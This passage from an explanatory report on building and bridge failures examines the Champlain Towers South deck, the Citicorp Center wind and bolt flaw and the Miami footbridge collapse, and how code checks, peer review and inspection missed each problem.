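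The punching formula above shows one likely gap. It includes the concrete's strength, the column's size and the slab's depth, but not the amount of steel over the column. If the builders of the hypothetical connection left out half of those bars, the formula would still give the same capacity. Separate rules on bending set how many bars the slab needed. Critical shear crack theory accounts for the steel's effect on punching, because a slab with less steel rotates more and its cracks open wider. American codes now use the theory to set a minimum amount of steel over each column.

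The integrity requirements limit the damage after a connection fails by making some of the slab's bottom bars run continuously through each column, so that a slab that has punched hangs from them instead of dropping. Champlain's designers had no such rule to follow, and a full check against the 1977 code would not have tested whether one failure could spread. This matters because the spread of damage into the tower, rather than the fall of the deck itself, killed most of the victims. The damage passed through joints whose concrete was weaker than that of the columns above and below, and which had almost no ties around their vertical bars.

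A deck that met the 1977 code would have been at least twice as strong at its weakest points as the one built, and would very probably have been standing in 2021. But if it had failed for some other reason, the code required little that would have kept the tower up. Foreman and colleagues expect no changes to the concrete code from the investigation, since its current edition already covers the column ties and the other details NIST has criticised.

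### At the permit and on site

The weakness in the design was visible on the drawings. NIST's design firm found it as an ordinary plan check would, by calculating the load on each connection and comparing it with the code's formula. Checking the invented connection by hand takes about ten minutes. Shortfalls were so common in the deck that a checker who picked a few columns at random would have had a good chance of finding one. According to SmartBrief's *This building collapse investigation could leave a lasting legacy*, some of the tower's columns also broke a simpler rule, with steel filling more than the 8 percent of their cross-section that the code allowed.

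Nobody knows whether anyone made such a check, because NIST found no records from the original construction and few from the building's early life. The missing records also leave open who examined the design, what they looked at, whether the engineer approved the changes to the steel, and whether an inspector noticed them. The investigators want owners and authorities to keep quality records and any peer review reports along with the drawings.

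An inspector on site could have caught the misplaced bars by measuring and counting, but only after workers laid the steel and before they poured the concrete. Codes now often require special inspections, in which qualified inspectors make extra checks on critical work like this. NIST suggests that these inspections may also do harm if builders take less care because they expect someone else to find their mistakes.

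### Inspecting a finished building

The repairs of the 1990s gave engineers a chance to reconsider the deck, since the work added weight and exposed the slab. A new calculation from the drawings would have revealed the weak design, and measuring the depth of the bars, which a handheld meter can do through the concrete, would have revealed the construction error.

Another chance came in 2018, when a structural survey found cracking, crumbling concrete and other damage that needed repair. The condominium association did not make the repairs immediately, which Foreman and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of money and possibly to a lack of urgency. An engineer's report can describe damage correctly and still leave the owners not knowing whether they have ten years or three to repair it. ACI 562, a performance-based code for assessing and repairing concrete buildings, requires the engineer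 to determine whether a building is dangerous but gives no guidance on how to tell the owner or the authorities how soon the repairs must happen or what they will cost. The American Society of Civil Engineers is rewriting its guide to structural assessments, last updated in 1999. It expects the new version to cover urgency and hopes to publish it by 2028.

Florida acted faster, through Senate Bill 4-D in May 2022, Senate Bill 154 in June 2023 and House Bill 913 in June 2025. According to Foreman and colleagues, the three laws require condominium buildings of three or more storeys to have a structural inspection at 30 years, or at 25 if they are within three miles of the coast, and every ten years after that. Associations must also commission reserve studies, which are meant to ensure that they have the money for repairs. The earlier threshold, in place since 1975, was 40 years, and Champlain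 Towers South reached that age in the year it fell. Under the new rules, its first inspection would have been due in 2006.

An inspection in 2006 would probably have recorded leaks and rust, but it might not have found the main problem. Inspectors of old buildings mostly look for deterioration, and a slab designed with too little strength looks the same as a sound one until it cracks. Earlier inspections would have caught Champlain's weakness only if visible damage had led an engineer to recalculate the deck. The International Code Council is drafting a standard for inspecting existing buildings that may require a visual assessment by a licensed professional every 10 to 15 years, which would have the same limitation. Mitrani-Reiser and Bell list structural monitoring and the rules for recertifying old buildings as possible subjects of NIST's recommendations.

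### The last three weeks

By early June 2021 the building showed warning signs that an engineer could have recognised. NIST's *Champlain Towers South Investigation Nears Completion of Technical Work* (2025) lists a sliding glass door that came off its frame, along with the jammed gate, the cracked planter and the leak. All but the leak were within a small area of the deck. But the investigators compiled the list afterwards from separate interviews and photographs. At the time, each person saw only one or two faults of the kind that old buildings often have, and somebody repaired the gate as if it were an ordinary gate fault. An engineer who heard about the gate and then looked at the garage ceiling below it could have had the slab propped and the building emptied.

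Residents cannot be expected to make that connection, Winkler (2026) argued in *NIST Releases Technical Findings on What Caused the 2021 Partial Collapse*, on a forum for civil engineers. Winkler asked whether people in ageing buildings could at least learn which signs to report, and to whom. One engineer wanted professionals to make a free first visit whenever someone reports a problem. Another, J.-Martin Hohberg, proposed that the engineer of record write a maintenance and monitoring plan that passes to each new owner and limits the weight of any garden above an underground garage. Such a limit would have given Champlain's owners a figure to compare with the weight of their planters and, in 1996, of the new paving.

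## Citicorp Center, New York, 1978

The engineers of Citicorp Center, a 59-storey office tower in midtown Manhattan, did the wind calculation that New York's code required. By contrast, the walkway connections in Kansas City and the pool deck in Surfside were weaker than their codes required. A year after Citicorp Center was finished, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that the calculation had missed the most dangerous wind. Welders strengthened the tower at night in the summer and autumn of 1978. The public learned why only when *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) appeared in the New Yorker. Engineers at NIST have since argued that the wind LeMessurier feared was not the worst one.

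### Four columns and 48 braces

A church owned the northwest corner of the site and gave it up on condition that Citicorp build a new church there, separate from the tower. LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, therefore had to keep the tower's columns off that corner. They stood the tower on a central core and four columns 114 feet high, one at the middle of each face, so the corners extend 72 feet out over the church and a plaza.

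Behind the aluminium skin, each face has six tiers of steel braces. Each tier is a V eight storeys high, called a chevron, whose two arms carry load from the corners of the building down to the column at the middle of the face. The braces resist the wind and carry about half of the building's weight, while the core carries the rest.

The frame was light, with 25,000 tons of steel against 60,000 in the Empire State Building, and light towers sway more. To keep the tenants comfortable, LeMessurier had a tuned mass damper installed at the top for $1.5 million, the first in the United States according to AIA Trust's *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (2016). The damper is a 410-ton concrete block that floats on a film of oil and is attached to large springs. When the tower moves, the block lags behind and the springs pull against the movement. The damper needed electricity, and nobody had designed it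 as a safety device.

### The wind check

New York's 1970 code set wind pressures in a table, which NIST's *Blown Away* reproduces. The pressures ranged from 20 pounds per square foot on the lowest 100 feet of a building to 35 above 600 feet. According to Morgenstern, engineers had to consider only wind blowing straight at a face of the building.

In an ordinary tower, checking winds perpendicular to the faces is usually enough. Suppose frames in the east and west faces resist wind from the north, and frames in the north and south faces resist wind from the west. A northwest wind of the same total force splits into a northern and a western part, each 71 percent of the total (1 ÷ √2), so each pair of frames carries less than it does in a face wind.

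All eight braces in each tier of Citicorp Center helped resist wind on any face, because the tower had no corner columns reaching the ground and the load had to travel through the braces to the middle of a face. A diagonal wind can be treated as two winds, each perpendicular to a face and each producing 71 percent of the brace force of a full wind on that face. Duthinh explains in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* that these forces add up in four of the braces and cancel in the other four. The total in the first four is about 141 percent, which agrees with the 40 percent increase that LeMessurier calculated in 1978.

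Engineers disagree about whether the code let designers ignore diagonal wind. According to Kremer's critical essay *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* (2002), the code required frames to resist wind "from any direction" until late 1968. One prominent engineer told Kremer that the requirement remained implicit afterwards, and a later text of the code, Justia's *Wind Loads And Earthquake Loads* (2006), includes it in nearly the same words. But Park, Duthinh and colleagues conclude in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019) that the 1970 edition can be read as requiring designers to consider only wind perpendicular to a building's faces.

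The code may not have been the only cause. LeMessurier said he first examined diagonal wind after the tower was occupied. Two senior colleagues told Kremer that the firm had considered diagonal wind early in the design and dismissed it. One of them, Stanley Goldstein, said the unusual structure had made it "seem obvious" that a frame designed for winds perpendicular to its faces could also withstand diagonal winds.

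### Bolts instead of welds

LeMessurier's design called for welded joints that made each brace as strong as a single piece. The steel contractor, Bethlehem Steel, proposed cheaper bolted joints and offered Citicorp a credit of $250,000. LeMessurier's New York office accepted the change in August 1974. On most buildings, this would have been a sensible way to save money.

At Citicorp, however, the joints were far more sensitive to wind than the braces themselves. Wind tries to pull a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, and the bolts carry only the difference. Suppose a face wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75. A diagonal wind that pulls with 140 units has to overcome the same weight:

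face wind: 100 − 75 = 25 units on the bolts

diagonal wind: 140 − 75 = 65 units on the bolts

The pull of the wind rises by 40 percent and the load on the bolts by 160 percent. The units are invented, but Morgenstern reports both percentages.

The steel institute's specification guarded against this effect by requiring extra strength in column joints. In July 1978 LeMessurier found that the New York team had classed the braces as trusses, which were exempt. Yet the braces acted as columns, carrying half of the building's weight. A reviewer who asked what load the braces carried could have questioned the classification without doing any wind calculation.

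As at the Hyatt, the people involved dispute who approved the change. LeMessurier said he learned of the bolts only in May 1978, in a phone call about another project. Robert McNamara, who managed the Citicorp work at the firm's main office, told Kremer that he and LeMessurier had discussed the proposal at the time and calculated how much the bolts' stretching would add to the tower's movement. The New York office then approved the details on the shop drawings.

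### Who found the problem

In June 1978 a student told LeMessurier by phone that a professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis claims to have been that caller and says he was a first-year architecture student in Newark who knew nothing about diagonal wind. Diane Hartley, a Princeton student writing a thesis on the tower, separately asked the firm about it. Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation* (2025) covers both students, according to Marani's review, *'The Great Miscalculation' Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis* (2025).

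LeMessurier told the caller that the columns were in the best place to resist diagonal wind. Then, while preparing a class on the subject, he calculated the forces that such a wind would put on the braces, and the result surprised him. He remembered the bolts and flew to New York, where he found that his team had designed them only for winds perpendicular to the building's faces.

Morgenstern and Kremer do not describe what the city's plan check had covered. In Morgenstern's account, officials first appear on 8 August 1978, when LeMessurier told them about the flaw. A plan checker who compared the design with the code's table would have found the face-wind calculation and had no obvious reason to ask for another. A later text of New York City's *Reference Standard 9* lets designers use wind-tunnel tests instead of the table if the building commissioner approves, so an official would at least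 see evidence about the particular building. The kind of peer review that Californian cities now organise for unusual towers could have raised the question before construction.

### The sixteen-year storm and the repair

On 26 July LeMessurier took his figures to Alan Davenport, whose laboratory at the University of Western Ontario had tested a model of the tower during its design. Davenport's team told him that vibration could push the increase above 40 percent, and gave him wind forces for every part of the frame. LeMessurier used these to check the frame joint by joint. He found that the weakest joint was at the thirtieth floor and concluded that the tower would fall if that joint broke.

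Based on New York's weather records, a storm strong enough to make the building fail could be expected once every 16 years on average, which means a chance of about 48 percent over ten years. With the damper running, the average was once every 55 years, but LeMessurier could not rely on the damper because a major storm might cut its power.

He told his insurers' lawyers on 1 August and Citicorp's managers the next day. Over the following weeks, welders covered more than 200 joints with steel plates two inches thick, working from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. behind plywood screens. Technicians kept the damper running, with emergency generators as backup, and strain gauges on the frame sent readings to an office a few blocks away.

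The lawyers had also brought in Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center. He refused to count the damper as protection because nobody had proved its value as a safety device, and he insisted on re-examining the whole tower. The floors turned out to be sound, but he had extra bracing added in case the columns were slightly out of plumb.

On 1 September Hurricane Ella was heading for New York. By then the welders had finished the most critical joints, and LeMessurier estimated that with the damper the tower could survive a 200-year storm. The hurricane turned out to sea. When the welding ended in October, the estimate was that the tower could survive a 700-year storm without the damper. LeMessurier recalled that Citicorp estimated the repair cost at $4.3 million, but the construction manager remembered spending $8 million.

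### The reanalysis

Four decades later, Park and colleagues checked whether diagonal wind had really been worse. The original wind-tunnel data were still private, so they used Tokyo Polytechnic University's published measurements of a square model with similar proportions. Sensors at 500 points on the model had recorded the pressure 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. The team used a computer to design a 49-storey frame resembling Citicorp's and apply the measured pressures to it moment by moment, scaled to a wind of 100 miles per hour at the roof. They then calculated the ratio of demand to capacity for selected parts, where a ratio of 1 means the part has reached its limit.

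Diagonal wind loaded the tower less than face wind. In the six braces examined, the highest ratios were 0.72 to 0.82 in a face wind and 0.53 to 0.61 in a diagonal wind. The peak overturning force was also about a third lower in a diagonal wind. When wind hits a face, swirls of air break away from alternate sides of the tower and rock it sideways, and in these data that sideways push was stronger than the push downwind.

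The team's model stood alone in open terrain, whereas the real tower has tall neighbours. Duthinh later gained access to the Ontario results, which came from a model that included the buildings within 2,000 feet and also showed larger overturning forces from face winds. Duthinh also used a lecture LeMessurier gave in 1995 to trace the source of the alarm. LeMessurier appears to have treated a diagonal wind as two full face winds pressing steadily at the same time, which doubles the load on four of the braces. But the forces in the two directions fluctuate and do not peak together. The computers of the 1970s could not calculate the load on each brace throughout the recorded data, so engineers had to assume how the peaks combined.

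The size of the problem depends heavily on that assumption:

| Treatment of a diagonal wind | Load on the four worst braces (face wind = 100) |
|---|---|
| Same total force as a face wind, split between two faces | 141 |
| Full face wind on both faces at once | 200 |
| 75 percent of a face wind on both faces, as in the 2017 US standard | 150 |
| Moment-by-moment analysis by Park and colleagues | about 74 |

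Duthinh cites the 75 percent rule as a sign that doubling was too severe. But Citicorp's braces would carry both 75 percent loads, so the standard's simple method would still require an engineer today to design them for 50 percent more load than wind on one face produces. The simple rule would have revealed the sensitivity that worried LeMessurier, even though a finer analysis suggests that real wind never produces that load.

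The reanalysis makes it likely that the sixteen-year figure was much too pessimistic. If the firm did study diagonal wind in the early 1970s and decide that face winds mattered more, as McNamara told Kremer, it was probably right. But NIST's statement that the repair was unnecessary is true only if the tower was safely designed for face winds, and leaving out the extra strength in the joints was a separate mistake. In the example above, a face wind 10 percent stronger than expected raises the load on the bolts by 40 percent, from 25 units to 35. Park and colleagues lacked a complete set of drawings, chose their own sizes for the steel and did not analyse the real joints, so it remains unclear whether the bolts were strong enough.

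The newer account of the danger has spread slowly. *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp tower* (2025), the American Society of Civil Engineers' review of Greenburg's book, still gives the one-in-16 annual chance of collapse and does not mention the reanalysis.

### Seventeen years of secrecy

On the morning of 8 August 1978, Citicorp's bank announced that some connections would get extra welding and that engineers "have assured us that there is no danger". A bank official attributed the work to new wind data. The laboratory had told LeMessurier that wind speeds might be slightly higher than predicted, and he had passed this on as a possible cover story. That afternoon he told the city's acting building commissioner and nine other officials the truth. The commissioner then repeated the bank's explanation to reporters. Citicorp, the police and the Red Cross planned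 to evacuate the tower and its surroundings, an area Kremer puts at 156 city blocks, in a storm, but they did not tell the people who lived and worked there.

Hoke (2007), the general counsel of the civil engineers' society, calls LeMessurier's conduct exemplary because he checked his calculations with outside experts, told the owner and proposed a repair. He had risked bankruptcy and disgrace to report a flaw he could have hidden. The construction manager, Arthur Nusbaum, thought that punishing engineers who confess would teach others to keep quiet. LeMessurier defended the "white lies" as a way to avoid spreading terror.

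The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board judged a closely similar hypothetical case more harshly. NSPE's *Citicorp Center Lessons* (2026) recounts that the board found both the structural engineer and the city engineer had acted unethically by keeping the danger secret. The board accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate concern, but not that an untested evacuation plan could replace warning people over several months.

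Fear of panic cannot justify the silence after October 1978, when the tower was safe. That August, LeMessurier had told the trade magazine *Engineering News Record* (ENR) that the building had well over the support it needed. In April 1995 he presented civil engineers with a paper on his forty years of wind engineering that discussed Citicorp at length but left out the crisis. Designers of other light towers with unusual bracing had no warning to check diagonal winds or how their joints were classified, and outside engineers could not look for errors in the calculations. LeMessurier's thirty-page record of the errors, *Project SERENE*, was still unpublished when Greenburg found it in a Harvard archive, according to ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*. Kremer also reports that LeMessurier told an audience at MIT about another important building, fifty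 storeys high and "totally under-designed", but declined to name it.

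## The Florida International University bridge, Miami, 2018

Florida International University wanted a footbridge across SW 8th Street, an eight-lane road that divided its Miami campus. The bridge was an unfamiliar type, so state rules required outside engineers to verify the design. A firm reviewed the design and certified the plans. On 15 March 2018, five days after the builders set the main span on its piers, the span fell onto cars waiting at a red light. Five people in the cars and one bridge worker died, and ten others were injured.

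The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to mistakes in the designer's calculations for one joint. Its report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), also explains how the review missed these mistakes.

### A single concrete truss

A truss is a frame of straight members joined in triangles. Most truss bridges are steel and have two trusses, one along each side. FIGG Bridge Engineers, the designer and engineer of record, used a single concrete truss down the middle. The walkway formed its bottom edge, a concrete canopy formed its top, and 12 concrete members connected them. Each diagonal member had its own angle and length, to line up with a steel pipe running up to a mast. The pipes made the bridge look as if it hung from cables, but their only structural function was to limit vibration.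 Investigators found no other design like it.

FIGG treated the bridge as redundant because the concrete contained many separate steel rods and cables. But the load had only one path to the piers, so the span would fall if a single truss member failed. Under the national bridge code, designers should increase the loads on such members by at least 5 percent. FIGG did not, but the NTSB calculated that a 5 percent increase would not have saved the bridge.

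To keep traffic moving, the builder, MCM, cast the 174-foot main span beside the road. On 10 March, a pair of wheeled transporters carried it into place. The main span would have to stand alone, with a pier at each end, until MCM built a second span across a canal.

### Florida's rule for unfamiliar bridges

The national code, published by AASHTO, an association of state highway officials, sets loads, formulas and safety factors for bridges. The footbridge was therefore subject to prescriptive rules, although nobody had built one like it. Florida's transport department, FDOT, added a procedural rule for unusual structures. Its manual put a bridge in "category 2" if, among other things, it used design concepts or construction techniques with less than five years of use in the state. The footbridge met this test and also qualified because it used post-tensioned concrete, which steel rods or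 cables squeeze from inside.

Every category 2 design needed an independent peer review. The manual required a "comprehensive, thorough independent verification of the original work", not just a check of the designer's calculations. Reviewers had to use different software and methods from the designer's, and their firm had to hold the state's qualification for complex concrete bridges. Their engineer then had to sign and seal a certificate that the plans complied with state and federal requirements. The manual listed ten things to confirm, including the design assumptions and results, but did not specifically mention the joints.

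### What held the joint together

The joint that failed was at the north end of the span, where the last diagonal (member 11) and the end vertical (member 12) met the deck. Member 11 sloped down to the deck at about 32 degrees, so it pushed outwards, towards the end of the bridge, with about 1.6 times the force it exerted downwards.

MCM poured the deck first and cast the truss members on top of it after it had hardened, which left a seam through the joint. Two things were meant to stop member 11 sliding along the seam. One was friction, which grows as the two surfaces press together harder. The other was a set of steel bars that crossed the seam and clamped it shut. The code combines them in a formula for the joint's capacity:

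capacity = 0.9 × friction factor × (steel area × steel strength + clamping force)

The clamping force is the downward press of member 11. The full formula also has a term for the bond between the two layers of concrete, which FIGG cautiously set to zero. With a roughened seam the friction factor is 1. Eight steel bars had a total area of 4.8 square inches and a strength of 60 kips per square inch, which gives 288 kips. FIGG and the Federal Highway Administration, which rechecked the design for the investigators, differed over the clamping force:

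FIGG: 0.9 × (288 + 1,233) = 1,369 kips

federal check: 0.9 × (288 + 967) = 1,130 kips

Load factors above 1 are meant for harmful loads. The bridge's own weight pushed member 11 outwards, but it also helped resist that push by pressing the seam together. FIGG multiplied the weight by 1.25 even when calculating this helpful effect, and added the weight of pedestrians, who might not be on the bridge. The highway administration strongly recommends a factor of 0.90 for helpful weight, but the code does not explicitly require it in this formula, so the federal check used 1.0.

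The code also limits the result to 1.5 kips per square inch of seam, or about 1,190 kips for this joint's 882 square inches after the 0.9 reduction. FIGG's 1,369 kips was therefore too high even with its own figure for the clamping force.

Neither mistake would have mattered if FIGG had calculated the outward push correctly. It calculated 978 kips, which is below even the federal figure for capacity.

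### Four computer models

FIGG built four computer models of the bridge: one of the main span on the transporters, one of the span standing alone on its piers, and two of the finished bridge. One of the finished-bridge models gave an outward push of 1,990 kips at the joint, but FIGG did not use that result in the joint's design. It used 978 kips, the larger of the results from the stand-alone model and the other finished-bridge model.

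Four engineers at the highway administration later modelled the span as it was when it collapsed, each with different software. Their results for the push agreed to within about 2 percent.

| Joint of members 11 and 12, in kips | Push (demand) | Capacity | Demand ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGG's design | 978 | 1,369 | 0.71 |
| FIGG's unused model, with FIGG's capacity | 1,990 | 1,369 | 1.45 |
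| Federal recalculation | 1,806–1,846 | 1,130 | 1.60–1.63 |

These figures include the code's safety factors, so they measure how far the design fell short of the code, not how close the bridge was to falling. The joint needed about 18 square inches of steel across the seam to meet the code, but it had 4.8.

The NTSB could not determine why FIGG disregarded the higher result. In the finished bridge, the mast's base and the second span would have resisted much of the push, which might have made the lower figure seem reasonable. But the second span had not been built by March 2018. FIGG's model of that stage, with the first span standing alone, gave an even lower figure than 978. The federal engineers could not find the source of that error, because FIGG had documented this stage in less detail than any other.

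An attentive checker could have noticed the problem by hand. FIGG took its clamping force of 1,233 kips from the model that it otherwise ignored and its push of 978 kips from another. A member at 32 degrees that presses down with 1,233 kips must push outwards with about 1,990 kips (1,233 × 1.61). The two figures could both be right only if something beyond the joint held member 11 back, and nothing there was designed to do so until MCM built the second span. FIGG was further off at the top end of member 11, where it designed the joint for a push of 133 kips and the federal models gave at least 1,254.

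The code's formula does not account for everything that affects a joint's strength. By the federal figures, the joint at the south end of the span fell further short of the code than the north joint that failed, with a demand more than twice its capacity. It held because the concrete around it was much thicker. The concrete at the north end was thinner, and four vertical sleeves and a drainpipe ran through it. The investigators concluded that these voids contributed to the failure.

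According to Construction Dive, FIGG said that forensic engineers it hired, Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates, had identified the cause as a failure to build the seam to the state's standard specifications. Those specifications required builders to roughen hardened concrete before pouring more on top, and investigators found that the seam had not been deliberately roughened. However, FIGG's drawings called for roughening at some other joints but not at this one. The federal capacity of 1,130 kips already assumes a rough seam. A smooth seam would have weakened the joint further, but it can't account for the gap between 1,130 and 1,800 kips.

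### How the fee and the review shrank

FIGG first planned to have another of its own offices check the design. In June 2016 FDOT told the firm that the reviewer had to be independent. FIGG had not budgeted for this and asked for bids. Louis Berger, an engineering firm, bid $110,000 for ten weeks' work that included analysing the joints. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000.

On 10 August Louis Berger warned FIGG that its price covered "a very thorough scope" and that a lower fee might mean less effort. The next day FIGG replied that the scope was unchanged but the fee was now $61,000. Louis Berger agreed and cut its schedule to seven weeks. MCM agreed to cover the cost. FIGG chose the reviewer and negotiated its fee. Critics of peer review also object to this arrangement elsewhere.

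Louis Berger followed the rule on software by building its own model of the bridge in a different program. The model gave the forces in the truss members of the finished bridge but did not examine the joints or the stages of construction. The engineer who did the work told investigators that he had suggested at the start that the joints be analysed, but that the time and budget for it "was not agreed upon with the designer". He also said that analysing the construction stages was outside the firm's scope. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the scope in the contract, and both the national code and the state's guidelines called for checks of the construction stages.

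Checking the joint would have taken little extra work, since the reviewer already had the force in member 11. It takes a few lines of calculation to split that force into shear along the joint and compression across it, and to put the compression into the code's formula. If the reviewer's model agreed with FIGG's unused model, the joint would have failed the check by a wide margin.

In February 2017 Louis Berger's engineer signed and sealed the certificate for the deck, truss and canopy. It stated that an independent review had verified the plans and that they complied with state and federal requirements. It did not mention that the review had left out the joints and the construction stages.

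After the NTSB announced its findings, ENR reported Louis Berger's defence that its contract had restricted it to the review FIGG asked for and that a highly qualified engineer had led the work. FIGG did set the terms, and the state manual did not name the joints, but the contract called for a review under that manual, and the firm certified that it had done one. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might have been prevented if the manual had required a check of the forces at every joint. A reviewer short of time could still have skipped that check, but FDOT's staff could then have looked for the calculation and seen that it was missing.

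### Who checked the reviewer

Louis Berger did not hold the qualification the review required. To get it, a firm needed at least three licensed engineers with five years' experience each in designing complex concrete bridges. Its predecessor company applied in 2013, and FDOT turned it down for lack of such experience. A data-processing error then put the company on the list of qualified firms on FDOT's website. When FIGG asked in July 2016, Louis Berger said it was qualified and cited the website. FDOT issues a letter to every firm it approves, but FIGG did not ask to see one, and FDOT did not compare the certificates with its own records.

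FDOT also gave up an earlier chance to see what the review covered. Its manual required a table of the reviewer's comments and the designer's answers when the plans were 90 percent complete. In August 2016 FDOT agreed to accept the plans for the deck, truss and canopy without this table. After the collapse, the department argued that the final certificate had covered the same matters.

The state's own engineers came closer to identifying the problem than the paid reviewer did. Thirty-seven people from FDOT, the university and other bodies commented on the plans. In June 2016 FDOT's engineers told FIGG to pay particular attention to "member interface shear", or sliding along the seams, at every stage of tightening the rods. FIGG answered that the final design would verify the stresses at each stage. In September FDOT recommended thicker, angled blocks of concrete where the truss met the deck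 and canopy at the ends of the span. FIGG decided that they were unnecessary under its analysis and that pedestrians might trip over them. FDOT didn't make the recommendation a formal comment, which FIGG would have had to resolve.

FDOT described its review as high-level and said that it neither made calculations nor checked FIGG's. It relied on the independent peer review for that. Its engineers had identified the right hazard 21 months before the collapse, but they left the calculations to the peer reviewer, which did not do them.

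### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February 2018, workers heard a loud crack as MCM removed the temporary supports under the span, which was still beside the road. They found cracks at the foot of member 11 and at the opposite end of the span. The bridge was carrying its own weight for the first time, and the NTSB takes the cracking as evidence that this weight alone was too much for the concrete at the joint. Bolton Perez, the firm that inspected the work for the university, sent photographs and asked whether FIGG had expected the cracks. On 7 March, FIGG answered that it expected MCM to seal the cracks near member 11 under the standard specifications.

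Because the ends of the span would overhang the transporters during the move, workers had tightened steel rods inside members 2 and 11 to keep the concrete compressed. Once the span was on its piers on 10 March, they loosened the rods as planned, and the cracks at the north end grew sharply. Two days later MCM sent FIGG more photographs and wrote that some of the cracks were "rather large and/or of concern". FIGG's design manager replied the next morning that the firm did not see a safety issue. That afternoon the engineer of record left an FDOT employee a similar voicemail.

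The cracks were three to four inches deep and over half an inch wide, more than 40 times the 0.016 inches that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. FDOT's specifications generally classed any crack deeper than half an inch as structural, which an inspector could have checked with a thin probe and a ruler. For such a crack, the engineer of record had to provide a signed and sealed evaluation of the remaining strength, and the engineer supervising the work had to approve it before any repair. FIGG instead gave its assurances by email, by telephone and in a meeting.

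FIGG recommended tightening the rods in member 11 again. The cracks had worsened when workers loosened the rods, so the firm wanted to reverse that step. But the joint had already moved, the span now rested on different supports, and cracked concrete and stretched steel do not recover. The rods also ran along member 11 at its shallow angle, so every 100 kips of tension added about 53 kips pressing on the seam and 85 kips pushing outward.

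Structural Technologies, the company that was to tighten the rods, wrote on 14 March that the engineer of record needed to analyse the bridge before any more work was done. MCM replied that FIGG had confirmed there was no safety issue. FIGG did not seek a peer review of the operation because it believed it was restoring an earlier condition, not changing the design.

The engineer of record looked at the cracks at about 8 a.m. on 15 March. An hour later he told a meeting of the university, FDOT, MCM and Bolton Perez that there was no safety concern. According to Bolton Perez's minutes, but not FIGG's, he also said the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs. Bolton Perez learned of the plan to tighten the rods only at this meeting, when the crew was already setting up. It asked for a written procedure and for a peer review of the repairs before they went ahead. Its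 specialist inspector for this kind of work was not on site.

The crew tightened the rods in steps and had just finished when the joint burst at 1:46 p.m. Members 11 and 12 slid out through the end of the deck, and the whole span came down in less than two seconds.

Six lanes were open under the bridge. FIGG and MCM knew how to get the road closed because they had arranged it for the move five days earlier. FDOT could have closed it at any time, and Bolton Perez could have done so with FDOT and the university. The university was responsible for running the project but had no licensed engineer on its staff. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that every organisation seemed to have reasoned that if the engineer of record said the bridge was fine, it must be fine. The people at the meeting were hearing from the firm whose calculations had been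 wrong, and nobody had made a second set of calculations.

### What changed afterwards

The NTSB made 11 recommendations in October 2019. It asked FDOT to make peer reviewers of category 2 bridges check the calculations for the forces at every joint, and to see a reviewer's qualification letter before accepting a certificate. It also wanted a rule requiring those responsible to close the bridge and the road beneath it when structural cracks first appear during construction, and to prop up the full weight of the span before investigating further. The NTSB also recommended that FDOT's own staff inspect unusual bridges that local bodies build with federal money.

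The NTSB also recommended that AASHTO, with help from the highway administration, require reasonable estimates of the forces along seams in concrete bridges and add guidance on redundancy. It recommended that FIGG train its staff to calculate the clamping force correctly.

Florida had already changed its law in July 2019 to require FDOT to review the plans of any transport project on, over or under FDOT's land for compliance with its design standards, whoever pays for the project. The change closes a gap for some projects but would not by itself have caught this error, because FDOT had reviewed the footbridge's plans without making any calculations.

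Florida's later rules on peer review are stricter in some respects. FDOT's design manual (2021) places a structure in category 2 if it is not on a list of familiar types, unless the department's structures office grants an exemption. That office must review all category 2 structures, according to a presentation on bridges built by others (FDOT, 2024). Firms that design footbridges now need the department's approval in advance. In another presentation, FDOT (2024) warned that having an earlier example in service does not justify waiving its design criteria. In both presentations, FDOT tells engineers to include the peer reviewer's certificate when the plans are 90 percent complete. The manual already required this in 2016, when FDOT let FIGG omit the certificate.

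## Earthquake design review of tall buildings in California

California's building departments keep more control over the review of tall buildings than Florida did over the review of the Miami footbridge, whose designer chose its reviewer and bargained down the fee. The California departments help choose the reviewers, list what they must examine and receive their findings directly. They do these reviews often, because engineers regularly ask to build towers that don't follow the code's earthquake rules. *Tall Buildings Safety Strategy* (2019), a study by the Applied Technology Council, a nonprofit engineering group, lists 156 buildings of 240 feet or more that had been built or permitted in San Francisco. Many of them are older than the city's current review procedure.

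### Why engineers depart from the code

The most common reason for review is that a building exceeds a height limit in the code. A concrete tower usually resists earthquakes with its core, a stiff box of walls around the lifts and stairs. The national loading standard, ASCE 7, allows a core to do this alone only up to 160 feet, or 240 feet if the walls are well distributed. A taller building must also have a frame of heavy beams and columns that can resist at least a quarter of the earthquake force. The frame adds cost, slows construction and puts deep beams across the windows, so developers would rather leave it out. STRUCTURE magazine's *Assisting in Innovation, Development, and Progress* reports that most American peer reviews concern tall buildings on the West Coast whose walls or braces exceed these limits.

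Some engineers also think the prescriptive rules are poorly suited to tall buildings. The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety (LADBS) notes in its bulletin *Alternative Design Procedure (Performance-Based Design) for Seismic Analysis and Design* (2017) that the same provisions cover everything from one-storey buildings to skyscrapers, and warns that they may make tall buildings less economical and less safe.

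### San Francisco's procedure

The San Francisco Department of Building Inspection adopted its design review procedure in 2008 as Administrative Bulletin AB-083 and last updated it in January 2023. The city has since replaced the building code that the 2023 version cites, according to Hanna's *Legislative Update* (2026). AB-083 covers new buildings over 160 feet, except essential facilities, that depart from at least one prescriptive earthquake rule.

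The engineer of record first sends the department's director a document called the Seismic Design Criteria. It describes the structure and the planned analysis, sets limits for the results, and lists and justifies every exception to the code. The outside reviewer examines the document and the director approves it. Any code rule not listed as an exception still applies. Under this procedure, the engineer of the five-storey buildings could not have told an official that missing column ties were part of a performance-based design unless the document had listed their omission.

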